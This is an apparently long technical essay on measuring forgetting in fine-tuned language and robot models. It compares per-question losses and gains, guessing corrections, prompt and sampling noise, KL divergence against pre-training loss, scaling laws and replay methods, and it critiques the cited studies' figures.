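The most direct comparison would test the robot model against the exact checkpoint it was trained from, using the same pictures, resolution, instruction and number of options. In Act2Answer, the vision-language models got a question, "Do you see the …?", while the robot models got a command to move the cube. Kachaev and colleagues checked the effect of this difference by also giving four vision-language models the command, still with two letters to choose from. On emotion, InternVL3.5-8B fell only from 95% to 88%, but Qwen3-8B fell from 86% to 55%. That 31-point drop came from rewording alone and is nearly as large as the 34-point gap between PrismaticVLM and OpenVLA on the same category. PrismaticVLM wasn't among the four models, so we don't know how much of its gap comes from the wording.

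The parent model also has to respond properly to the test's prompts. PaliGemma-3B, from the family on which π0 is built, scored 47% on colour when answering in words, while π0 scored 86% when answering by placing objects. The 39-point gap is better explained by PaliGemma not responding properly to this kind of prompt than by robot training improving colour recognition, so PaliGemma's low scores can't serve as a reference.

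The way the models answer is the hardest thing to hold constant. An experimenter could attach a movement module to a frozen copy of the parent and train only that module to place cubes, using instructions that require no special knowledge. Any later difference between how this copy and the robot model choose between pictures would then be better evidence of forgetting. But the frozen parent might never learn to move well enough. In the VL-Think study, OpenVLA's success rate on robot tasks was 5% or less when only its image encoder was frozen during fine-tuning.

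The alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the correct side from the model's internal activations, without using its words or movements. In the Act2Answer study, Kachaev and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of the robot models, using four categories: attribute, state, emotion and counting. OpenVLA's choices were at chance in all four, but the best probe on its vision-language layers averaged about 69%. For π0, the best probes averaged 65% in the vision-language part and 55% in the part that produces movements. Some information about the answer therefore seems to reach the middle of these models without affecting where the robot puts the cube.

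The 69% is probably somewhat too high, because picking the best of many layers favours lucky results. Kachaev and colleagues also calculate a "retention" score from the probes, but it compares the movement part of a robot model with its vision-language part, not the model before and after fine-tuning. Training the same probes on PrismaticVLM, with the same pictures and instructions, would allow that before-and-after comparison. If they also reached 69%, OpenVLA would be failing on these questions mainly because it doesn't use the information properly. If they reached 90%, fine-tuning would have removed much of the information, or at least made it harder for a simple classifier to find.

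## Counting answers lost and gained, question by question

Most of the comparisons so far subtract one average accuracy from another, so every answer a model gains cancels one it loses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that this makes little sense for knowledge, because learning the name of one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They counted losses and gains separately for about 30 pairs of text models, each a model before and after further training. Most of the trained models, including some whose average accuracy had risen, had lost the right answer to between 3% and 13% of the questions.

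### Two counts instead of one

Both models answer the same $N$ questions, and the experimenter compares their results one question at a time:

$$\text{lost} = \frac{\text{number right before, wrong after}}{N} \qquad \text{gained} = \frac{\text{number wrong before, right after}}{N}$$

Harmon and colleagues call the first share forgetting and the second backward transfer. The net figure used in earlier sections, $F_{\text{acc}}$, equals the share lost minus the share gained. In this invented test of 1,000 questions, it is zero:

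| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 580 | 120 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 70% both before and after fine-tuning, but the model now gets 120 questions wrong that it used to get right. Something similar happened when Meta trained its open model Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions. After a correction for guessing, the model had lost correct answers on 10.8% of the questions and gained them on 11.4%.

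*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the same count for model upgrades, before it was used to measure forgetting, and called it the negative flip rate. Some later papers use a different denominator. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the number of questions the old model got right, which would turn the 12% lost in the table into 17%. A model can lose many answers even when its average score changes little. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one.

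### Removing lucky guesses

Most tests of knowledge are multiple choice, so some right answers are lucky guesses. If a model guesses correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards, it seems to have forgotten the answer, even though it never knew it.

To estimate how often this happens, Harmon and colleagues start from the same assumption as the ImageWikiQA estimates above, that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the $k$ options. A random pick is wrong $k-1$ times out of $k$, so there should be one lucky answer for every $k-1$ wrong ones. With accuracy $A$, the share of lucky answers is

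$$x = \frac{1-A}{k-1}$$

A model that scores 80% on four-option questions gets 20% wrong. By this formula, another 6.7% are lucky guesses, and it really knows 73.3%.

To get the losses due to chance, they multiply the share of lucky answers before training by the share of wrong answers afterwards:

$$\text{lost by chance} = \frac{1-A_{\text{ref}}}{k-1}\,(1-A_{\text{ft}})$$

They subtract the estimated chance losses from the share of answers lost and replace any negative result with zero. The formula for chance gains gives the same number, so the correction normally doesn't affect the net change. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and the model gains no correct answers, the chance losses are 6.7% × 30%, or 2%, and the corrected loss is 10% − 2%, or 8%. The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.

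The paper explicitly assumes that models guess uniformly and that guesses before and after training are independent. The multiplication also requires that questions a model couldn't answer before training are no more likely than others to be ones it can't answer afterward. This holds for a model that knows nothing. If it guesses randomly on yes-or-no questions both before and after training, it will show a loss of 25%, and the formula removes all of it. The assumption is poor for a model that knows a lot, because most of the questions it couldn't answer before are ones it still can't answer.

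Suppose the model that scores 80% takes the same 1,000-question test twice without changing, but makes new guesses each time. It answers 733 questions correctly without guessing and guesses on the other 267, getting 67 right by luck. On the second attempt, it will get about 50 of those 67 wrong, and it will correctly guess about 50 of the 200 it first got wrong. It therefore appears to lose 5% of the questions and gain another 5%. The formula subtracts only 1.3 percentage points from the loss, which leaves a false loss of 3.7%.

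The correction can also be too large. A model that doesn't know an answer may pick the same wrong option every time. Its score on that question then never changes by chance, so subtracting an estimate of chance losses would hide real losses.

### Small losses and large ones

Harmon and colleagues used twelve mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), and six sets of maths problems that require a written answer. They covered four kinds of training:

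- further pre-training on code or maths
- instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests
- reasoning training that starts from a base model, meaning one with no instruction tuning
- reasoning training that starts from an instruction-tuned model

Reasoning training uses worked solutions, or rewards for correct answers, to teach a model to think through a problem before answering. The table gives a selection of the overall results as percentages of all questions, after the correction for guessing:

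| Training | Model afterwards | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Pre-training on maths | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
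| Reasoning, from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 50.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, little data | LIMO v1 32B | 74.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, much data | INTELLECT-2 32B | 79.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning, much data (code) | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, much data (maths) | OpenMath2 8B | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

INTELLECT-2 lost and gained few correct answers, and the researchers suspect that training changed the model little. OpenMath2 lost more than half of its starting model's correct answers.

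The paper calls a loss below 10% low and one above 20% high, and concludes that common training methods cause far less forgetting than earlier research suggested. That conclusion is fair for most of these models, but "low" is a generous label. Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B lost the correct answer on 8.2% of all questions, which is about a seventh of the questions the base model answered correctly.

Models trained on a mix of subjects generally lost less than those trained only on maths or code, and models trained on little data lost little. Losses did not differ systematically between models trained on worked solutions and those trained with rewards. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the published models also differ in size, starting point and much else. The effect of size is also less regular than the paper's summary implies. Losses in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models fell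 steadily from 13.0% at 3 billion parameters to 8.4% at 32 billion. But before instruction tuning, the same models' losses from pre-training on code were 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4%, from smallest to largest.

### False losses from sampling

Guessing is only one reason a model might answer the same question differently on two attempts. Harmon and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning and sampled each token at random, with a preference for the more probable ones. A slip in the middle of a calculation can then turn a right answer into a wrong one. If an unchanged model gets question $i$ right with probability $p_i$, the expected share it loses between two attempts is

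$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,(1-p_i)$$

A question with $p_i = 0.9$ produces a false loss 9% of the time, and one with $p_i = 0.5$ does so 25% of the time. The correction for guessing can't detect most of these false losses, because it uses only the average accuracies and the number of options. It doesn't apply to problems with a written answer.

Scoring the reference model twice measures these false losses without assuming anything about how it guesses. If the reference model loses 4% between its two runs and the fine-tuned model loses 11% relative to the reference, training probably accounts for about 7 points. The fine-tuned model may be more or less consistent than the reference, so scoring it twice is worthwhile too.

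*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that two answers sampled from Qwen-3 8B to the same question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. About half of those differences, or 3.3% of cases, would count as losses. Always choosing the most probable token reduces the problem, but repeated runs of four models with that setting still differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

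Harmon and colleagues scored every dataset with at least three random seeds. As a check, they calculated losses using only questions on which two runs agreed, both before and after training. These losses correlated strongly with the corrected losses across benchmarks. The correlation supports the ranking of the benchmarks but doesn't confirm the size of the losses, because a measure that was always three points too high would correlate just as well.

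INTELLECT-2 gives a better idea of the noise floor. If it and its starting model had guessed independently whenever they didn't know an answer, the correction would have left a false loss of about 3%, assuming every question had four options. The reported loss was only 1.3%, so the two models evidently repeat most of their mistakes. Weaker models are unsure of more answers, so their noise floor could be higher. The losses of 10% or more are unlikely to be mainly noise, but LIMO's 2.6% might be. The researchers have released their results for individual questions, so anyone could compare two runs of the same starting model.

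### False losses from a changed prompt

Rewording a prompt usually changes results more than sampling again does. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, disagreement between Qwen-3 8B's answers to TruthfulQA questions rose from 6.6% to 17.2% when the questions were worded in different but equivalent ways. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning made paired scores vary 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning it did.

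A change in how a model formats its answers can look like forgetting. In Harmon and colleagues' first tests of the Qwen coding models, which used a chat-style prompt with no examples, the models seemed to have lost a great deal. Many had put the answer inside a piece of code, where the scoring software couldn't find it. Much of the loss disappeared when the prompt included a few solved examples showing the format.

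Harmon and colleagues gave all base models solved examples, but told instruction-tuned models only to think step by step and finish with a letter. On MMLU, the base models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of a different prompt. Llama 3.1 gained 19.3% of the multiple-choice maths questions after instruction tuning, but part of that gain may come from being allowed to work through the problem. Comparing one base model with another, or one instruction-tuned model with another, avoids most of this difficulty.

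The largest loss in the table, 28.8% for OpenMath2, has the same weakness. The paper lists OpenMath2 among models trained from instruction-tuned ones, but its "known before" figures match those of the Llama 3.1 base model in every category, so the loss is probably partly due to a change of prompt. Llama 3.1 Instruct started from the same base model and lost only 10.8% with the same change, so the prompt alone can't explain OpenMath2's loss unless OpenMath2 is unusually bad at following the answer format.

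Some answers may count as lost only because the model gave them in the wrong format. Some of the code-reasoning models answered with a number when the prompt asked for a letter. To catch such cases, the researchers had another language model extract the answers. This made Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct less of an outlier but left the overall trends unchanged. Testing both models with both prompts would show how much of a loss depends on the format.

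### Leaving out benchmarks that improved

Even with reliable counts for each question, researchers must choose which questions to include and how to group them. Harmon and colleagues sorted nearly 100 small tests into categories and reported some of the largest losses under "Culture", where Llama 3.1 Instruct lost 25.3%. But the category has only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, so its results are weak evidence about culture in general. The researchers also grouped tests partly by the similarity of their patterns of loss and gain, which makes the categories look more distinct than categories chosen in advance might.

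Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, went further and left out two benchmarks because of their results. Muon and Adam are optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Most open models come from pre-training with Adam, and the researchers suspected that fine-tuning them with Muon would do more damage. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on maths problems and tested it on commonsense and science questions, averaging over three training runs:

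| | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.0 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 44.0 | 78.7 | 63.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, Adam | 36.3 | 56.7 | 72.3 | 42.2 | 76.6 | 56.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, Muon | 35.0 | 56.2 | 69.5 | 40.2 | 75.9 | 55.4 |

They dropped WinoGrande and BoolQ because scores on both improved after fine-tuning. They reasoned that an improvement isn't forgetting, and that including it would mask the damage they wanted to study. The main text gives a slightly different description, saying that they left out tasks with "negligible" forgetting.

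This is defensible for comparing the two optimisers, since both are evaluated on the same five benchmarks. But the paper doesn't give scores for the two missing benchmarks, and Muon's disadvantage would disappear if it had beaten Adam by about 3.7 points on each of them.

The exclusion is harder to defend if the average is meant to measure how much general ability the model lost, because only benchmarks that showed a decline were included. With Adam, the average fell by 6.7 points over five benchmarks. Including the two excluded benchmarks would reduce that drop to 4.8 points if their scores hadn't changed, and further if both had improved. A higher score on a benchmark also doesn't show that the model forgot nothing, because it might have gained 8% of the answers and lost 5%. Reporting losses and gains separately would have let Qu and colleagues keep all seven benchmarks without the gains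 hiding the losses.

The size of the fall also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are two parts of the same collection of science questions, and together they account for over three quarters of the total fall with Adam. Counting ARC once, as the average of its two parts, would reduce the fall over the remaining benchmarks from 6.7 points to 5.2.

### Averages that hide a loss

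Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from average scores in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* They trained eight Qwen models on German medical text, then merged each one with its original by blending their weights. They tested general abilities on five German-language benchmarks. Each merged model matched or exceeded its original's average, and they concluded that there was no catastrophic forgetting.

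An average over varied tests is a reasonable summary for a hospital that wants to know whether a model has become worse overall. It can't show that the model kept each ability. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 78.77 | 76.19 | −2.58 |
| MMMLU (exam questions) | 69.98 | 71.00 | +1.02 |
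| ARC-Challenge | 50.43 | 52.56 | +2.13 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.81 | 74.62 | +1.81 |
| HellaSwag | 58.55 | 61.26 | +2.71 |
| Average | 66.11 | 67.13 | +1.02 |

The fall in maths is only about 1.6 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, so it may be chance. Qwen3-4B before merging is a clearer example of how an average of five benchmarks can hide a large loss. Its maths score fell from 71.19% to 57.92%, while its average fell by just 0.63 points. Merging brought the maths score back to 72.18%, so this doesn't contradict the conclusion about the merged models.

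A large gain can hide losses in the same way. The merged Qwen2.5-7B improved by 17.67 points on GSM8K, which accounts for about 3.5 points of the 4.6-point rise in its average. Training on medical text is unlikely to have improved its arithmetic that much. The original 7-billion-parameter model had scored only 3.5 points more than the 3-billion one, so it may have been able to solve many of the problems but given its answers in a form the scoring software didn't accept.

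One of the averages is also wrong. The paper gives 41.76% for the original Qwen2.5-3B, but its five scores average 50.16%. With the correct average, the merged model gains 0.7 points rather than 9.1, and the version before merging loses 0.6 points rather than gaining 7.8.

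## Pre-training loss and the choice of reference

An average over benchmarks depends on which benchmarks researchers choose. A common alternative for text models is the loss on held-out text similar to the pre-training data. This loss tests the model on every token and requires no answer key or particular answer format. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) and *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) both measure forgetting this way, although the second uses a set of benchmarks for its one-billion-parameter models.

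Another approach compares the fine-tuned model's predictions with those of the original model instead of with real text. This measure and the loss on real text can disagree about whether a model has got worse. Both need a reference model, and changing the reference can change the result from an improvement to a decline.

### Real text or the original model's predictions

The pre-training loss is the cross-entropy from the first section, applied to every token of a document:

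$$L_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_t$ is the real token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it.

The second measure replaces the real token with the original model's probabilities for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$H(p_0, p_{\text{ft}}) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_0(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p_{\text{ft}}(v \mid x_{<t})$$

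The original model doesn't score zero on this measure, because it isn't certain of its own predictions. Subtracting its score leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_{\text{ft}}) = H(p_0, p_{\text{ft}}) - H(p_0, p_0)$$

The original model's score stays the same throughout fine-tuning, so the cross-entropy and the KL divergence rise and fall together. The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise.

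Suppose the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the models consider only three tokens for the last word:

| Next token | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sydney | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Melbourne | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The loss on the real token falls from 1.20 to 0.36 because the fine-tuned model has learned the right answer. But the cross-entropy against the original model rises from 1.03 to 1.37, which gives a KL divergence of 0.34. This improvement therefore appears as drift when the original model is the reference.

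KL divergence measures any change in the model's predictions, including improvements, and not only forgetting. Its advantage over average loss is that improvements on some tokens can't cancel damage on others.

The loss on real text can also rise when the model's knowledge is intact. Marek and colleagues point out that if a document begins with only a generic start marker, nothing indicates which collection it comes from. A model fine-tuned on Spanish may then assign a higher probability to Spanish text, so its loss on the opening of an English document goes up even if its English is no worse. They avoided this by starting each document with a marker for its collection.

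Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in a model pre-trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Its loss on French text rose early, but for about the first 100 steps it could still use French sentences to predict the English that followed. When they put French back into the training data during that period, the model recovered its French immediately.

### Kalajdzievski's case against benchmark scores

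*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, January 2024) argues for measuring forgetting against the original model's predictions. The paper gives three reasons for rejecting scores based on correct answers. If the original model was poor at a task, its score can't fall much. Fine-tuning may help with some questions while hurting others, which hides the damage. And if the original model gave the correct token a low probability, that probability may barely move even when the model's preferred answer changes.

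Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat for 200 steps on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions answered by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model gave the same answer as before on just 67.2% of the questions. Kalajdzievski takes this to mean that the model now succeeds or fails on a different 32.8% of them. That overstates the change, because some answers will have moved from one wrong option to another. Given the net fall of 2.1 points, at most 17.5% of the answers went from right to wrong. The true figure could be much lower, and finding it would require counting losses and gains separately.

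For the main experiment, Kalajdzievski used the original model's predicted next token as the target and measured the loss on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. In the Australia example, the target would be "Sydney", and the loss would rise from 0.69 to 1.61. This loss is close to KL divergence but not equivalent. If fine-tuning had instead raised the probability of "Sydney" from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss would have improved even though the predictions had changed.

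Kalajdzievski trained the same Llama model with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, which means adjusting between about 20 million and 640 million numbers. Each run lasted 260 steps, on either OpenOrca or news articles published after Llama 2's release. After leaving out the first 50 steps as a warm-up, the paper reports a nearly straight line:

$$L_{\text{f}} = s - c\,L_{\text{new}}$$

$L_{\text{f}}$ is the forgetting score and $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the fine-tuning data. The slope $c$ was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles, with $R^2$ values of 0.945 and 0.974. So when the loss on OpenOrca fell by 0.1, the forgetting score rose by about 0.17, whatever the rank.

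Kalajdzievski concludes that neither stopping early nor training fewer parameters can avoid forgetting at a given level of performance on the new data. The evidence supports this for one model, trained with LoRA and without any old data. The measure may also overstate forgetting, because it would count a better prediction on Wikipedia text as forgetting if the original model had predicted something else.

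A single drift score also doesn't show which ability has suffered. The news model did much worse on ARC than the OpenOrca model, but better on safety. Of 50 harmful requests, the original model refused 32, the news model 24 and the OpenOrca model 16. Neither fine-tuned model refused a request that the original had accepted, so the news model had lost 25% of the original's refusals and the OpenOrca model 50%.

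### The effect of 1% pre-training data

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, again measured the loss on real pre-training text, which they could do because they had pre-trained the models themselves, in five sizes from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. In 1,500 runs, they fine-tuned these models on 12 kinds of text, including maths problems, emails and court opinions, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens. Pre-training data made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the mix.

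In each run, the loss on held-out text from the new domain fell and then rose as the model began to memorise its training data. Bethune and colleagues measured forgetting at the point where this loss was lowest. Runs on larger datasets take more steps to reach that point, so the effect they report for more data also includes the effect of more training.

They fitted this law separately for each domain:

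$$L_{\text{PT}} = L_{\text{PT}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$L_{\text{PT}}^{0}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, $N$ the model's size and $p$ the share of pre-training data in the mix. The other letters are fitted constants. Forgetting increases with $D$ and decreases with $N$. $B$ determines how much the pre-training data reduces forgetting, and ranges from 263 for court opinions to 9,135 for maths problems.

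The published constants give these approximate rises in loss for the smallest model with 30 million new tokens:

| Fine-tuning text | No pre-training data | 1% pre-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| arXiv papers | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that mixing 1% pre-training text into the fine-tuning data is enough to protect a model from forgetting, with almost no harm to performance on the new task. In one run, that 1% was only about 600,000 tokens. Their conclusion is fair for the maths problems, but for arXiv papers the pre-training loss still rose by 0.2, which is substantial.

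The law's constant term $E$, about 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain, is a rise in loss separate from the effect of the new data. Pre-training ended with a very low learning rate, and fine-tuning restarted at a higher one. According to the researchers, that restart would undo some of the improvement from the end of pre-training even if the model trained only on its old data. For the largest model, fine-tuned on arXiv papers without any old data, $E$ accounts for about half the total rise of 0.11. A control run that continued on pre-training data at the same learning rate as fine-tuning would separate the effect of the restart from that of the new text.

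### What a fitted curve assumes about later training

Kalajdzievski also fitted a law for how forgetting depends on the number of training steps $N$ and the number of trained parameters $P$. With the constants combined, it is

$$L_{\text{f}}(P,N) = C - k\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}$$

As $N$ and $P$ grow, the bracket shrinks towards zero and forgetting approaches the ceiling $C$, which is 0.986 for OpenOrca. The ceiling follows from the paper's assumption that the fine-tuning loss has a floor. Because the straight line relates forgetting to that loss, forgetting has to level off when the loss does.

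A simple logarithmic curve has no ceiling. The table compares the law at rank 64 with a logarithmic curve drawn through its values at steps 50 and 260:

| Step | Kalajdzievski's law | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 120 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 260 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2,600 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 26,000 | 0.97 | 1.26 |

Over the range Kalajdzievski measured, the two curves never differ by more than 0.02, which would be hard to see in a noisy run. From there to step 26,000, the logarithmic curve rises about five times as much as the other. A good fit over 260 steps therefore doesn't help much in choosing between them.

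Both curves also assume that the same process continues throughout training. This was not true of Luo and colleagues' small models, which began to lose the ability to interpret deleted grammar rules only long after they had stopped producing those rules. Until then, their loss on a test of that ability stayed close to the best possible value, so a curve fitted to that period would have shown no forgetting at any later point.

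The researchers attribute the late damage to random noise in the weight updates, which accumulates after the model's output has settled. The time until the output changes is proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, while the time until the internal damage appears is proportional to $1/\eta^2$. At a third of the learning rate, the output change takes three times as long to appear and the internal damage nine times as long, so a short run at a low learning rate is especially likely to end before the damage appears.

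A law can also fail when the training method changes. Kalajdzievski tested the OpenOrca fits on other methods, including full fine-tuning, training only the top three layers, and IA3, which adjusts about 1.1 million parameters. The straight line's $R^2$ fell from 0.945 to 0.185, mainly because it underestimated forgetting for IA3 and the top three layers. The law with $P$ and $N$ fit better, with an $R^2$ of 0.871.

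Bethune and colleagues' law passed a more modest test. They fitted it to runs with models of up to 334 million parameters and up to 3 million tokens of data, then predicted the results for models up to four times as large with up to ten times as much data. The average error was 0.83% of the whole loss, most of which was known before fine-tuning. On a loss of 3, that would be about 0.025, a large share of the rise in loss in runs with mild forgetting.

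### One final score, four references

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an instruction-tuned model, which scores 67% on a general test at the end. These invented figures show how four reasonable references give four different results:

| Reference | Its score (%) | $F_{\text{acc}}$ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint where fine-tuning started | 66 | −1 |
| The base model, before instruction tuning | 62 | −5 |
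| The best checkpoint during fine-tuning | 69 | 2 |
| The developer's published score for the starting checkpoint | 70 | 3 |

The model has improved by the first two and forgotten something by the last two.

The starting checkpoint is the right reference for measuring the effect of this fine-tuning run. A comparison with the base model also includes the effect of the instruction tuning in between, so fine-tuning could erase all four points that instruction tuning had added and the comparison would still show no forgetting. The same problem arises when several stages of training separate a robot model from its vision-language parent.

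Researchers who train a model on a series of tasks often use the best earlier score as the reference. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) defines forgetting as the fall from a task's highest accuracy since the model learned it. It also reports "backward transfer", the change from the accuracy just after learning. (Harmon and colleagues use "backward transfer" for the share of answers gained.) The highest accuracy can't be lower than the accuracy just after learning, so the first measure always shows at least as much forgetting as the second. If the 66% in the table were the score just after learning, the model would have 2 points of forgetting and 1 point of positive backward transfer. Using the best score helps detect a decline after an early gain, but the highest of many noisy readings is partly luck, like the lowest loss that Singh reported for AEGIS.

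A published score is the weakest reference, because the developer may have used a different prompt, more solved examples or a different scoring rule. In the table, the published score and the starting score are for the same weights, so the 4-point gap between them comes entirely from differences in testing. Testing the reference model and the fine-tuned model the same way removes this problem.

### Replay on Demand's two measures

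*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the starting checkpoint as the reference and measured forgetting in two ways. The study continued training open models on legal or German text while mixing in older data (replay). Its method picks the old examples whose loss has risen most since continued training began, then chooses between these and new examples to fill each batch.

The first measure is the rise in loss on held-out general text, which they divided into 14 sources:

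$$F_{\text{val}} = \sum_{o} w_o \max\big(0,\; L_{\text{ft}}(o) - L_{\text{ref}}(o)\big)$$

Here $w_o$ is source $o$'s share of the text. Setting negative changes to zero stops an improvement on one source, for example code, from hiding a decline on another, such as encyclopaedic text. Improvements and declines within a source can still cancel out.

This measure somewhat favours Replay on Demand, which selects its training examples by the same kind of rise in loss. The separate capability tests are therefore important. They are multiple-choice benchmarks, grouped into knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability. Thede and colleagues averaged the fall in accuracy over the four groups, again counting any improvement as zero.

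These are some of the results for German. The blended models combine 60% of the original weights with 40% of the weights trained on German alone.

| Model | Training | Loss on German | $F_{\text{val}}$ | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B | none (reference) | 2.478 | 0 | 0 |
| | German only | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| | 32% replay | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| | Replay on Demand | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 |
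| | blended weights | 2.076 | 0.095 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | none (reference) | 2.164 | 0 | 0 |
| | German only | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| | 17% replay | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| | Replay on Demand | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |
| | blended weights | 1.938 | 0.091 | 0.6 |

All the measures show that training on German alone did the most damage and that replay prevented much of it. The results are mixed for the blended models, which forgot more than Replay on Demand as measured by loss but lost almost no accuracy. The same pattern appears in the legal experiments. Blending may make a model less confident without changing many of the answers it ranks highest, although the paper doesn't test this. The blended models also learned much less German, so they aren't better overall.

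For Qwen, the measures also rank Replay on Demand and 17% replay in opposite orders. The gaps between the two methods are small, and Thede and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the reversal may be noise.

The legal experiment also shows how inaccurate a fitted law can be when extrapolated far beyond its data. Without replay, the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron's loss on general text rose by 0.553 after training on a legal corpus of roughly 5 billion tokens. Bethune and colleagues' law for court opinions predicts a rise of less than 0.1 for that model size and amount of data. They fitted it to models about a tenth as large, trained on at most 30 million new tokens. They also pre-trained their models on roughly 100 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1,700 for Nemotron. Marek and colleagues found that models of the same size forget more after longer pre-training, which could explain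 part of the gap. The architecture, learning rate and test data also differ, so this comparison doesn't identify the cause of the error.

### When the pre-training data are private

Nemotron's pre-training data are available, but Qwen's are not, so Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's data for both models. This makes the loss harder to interpret for Qwen. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the change in loss on a body of text is approximately

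$$g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the starting weights and $H$ describes how the loss curves around them. On a model's own pre-training text, training has already brought $g$ close to zero, so small changes in the weights have little room to lower the loss. On unfamiliar text, $g$ isn't zero, and the model can lower its loss by learning that text's style and content. This gain can hide damage to older abilities.

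KL divergence from the original model avoids this problem because it is lowest when the model hasn't changed, whatever the text. Thede and colleagues describe this option but don't use it. KL divergence requires the original model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, while their loss-based measure needs only one stored number per sequence.

Marek and colleagues compared ordinary loss and KL divergence in training by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a hardware design language. They measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three knowledge and science benchmarks. Because the original Llama data aren't public, they used pre-training text from another model, OLMo 3. Adding the ordinary loss on this text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning on Verilog alone, while penalising KL divergence on the same text almost eliminated forgetting. So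 a falling loss on substitute text isn't good evidence that a model has kept its abilities.

A third option is to have the original model write the test text. Marek and colleagues gave the Llama model only its start-of-text marker, and it produced documents resembling pre-training data, such as a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) uses the same approach to estimate KL divergence. On text $x$ sampled from the original model, the average rise in loss equals the divergence:

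$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}\big[\log p_0(x) - \log p_{\text{ft}}(x)\big] = \text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_{\text{ft}})$$

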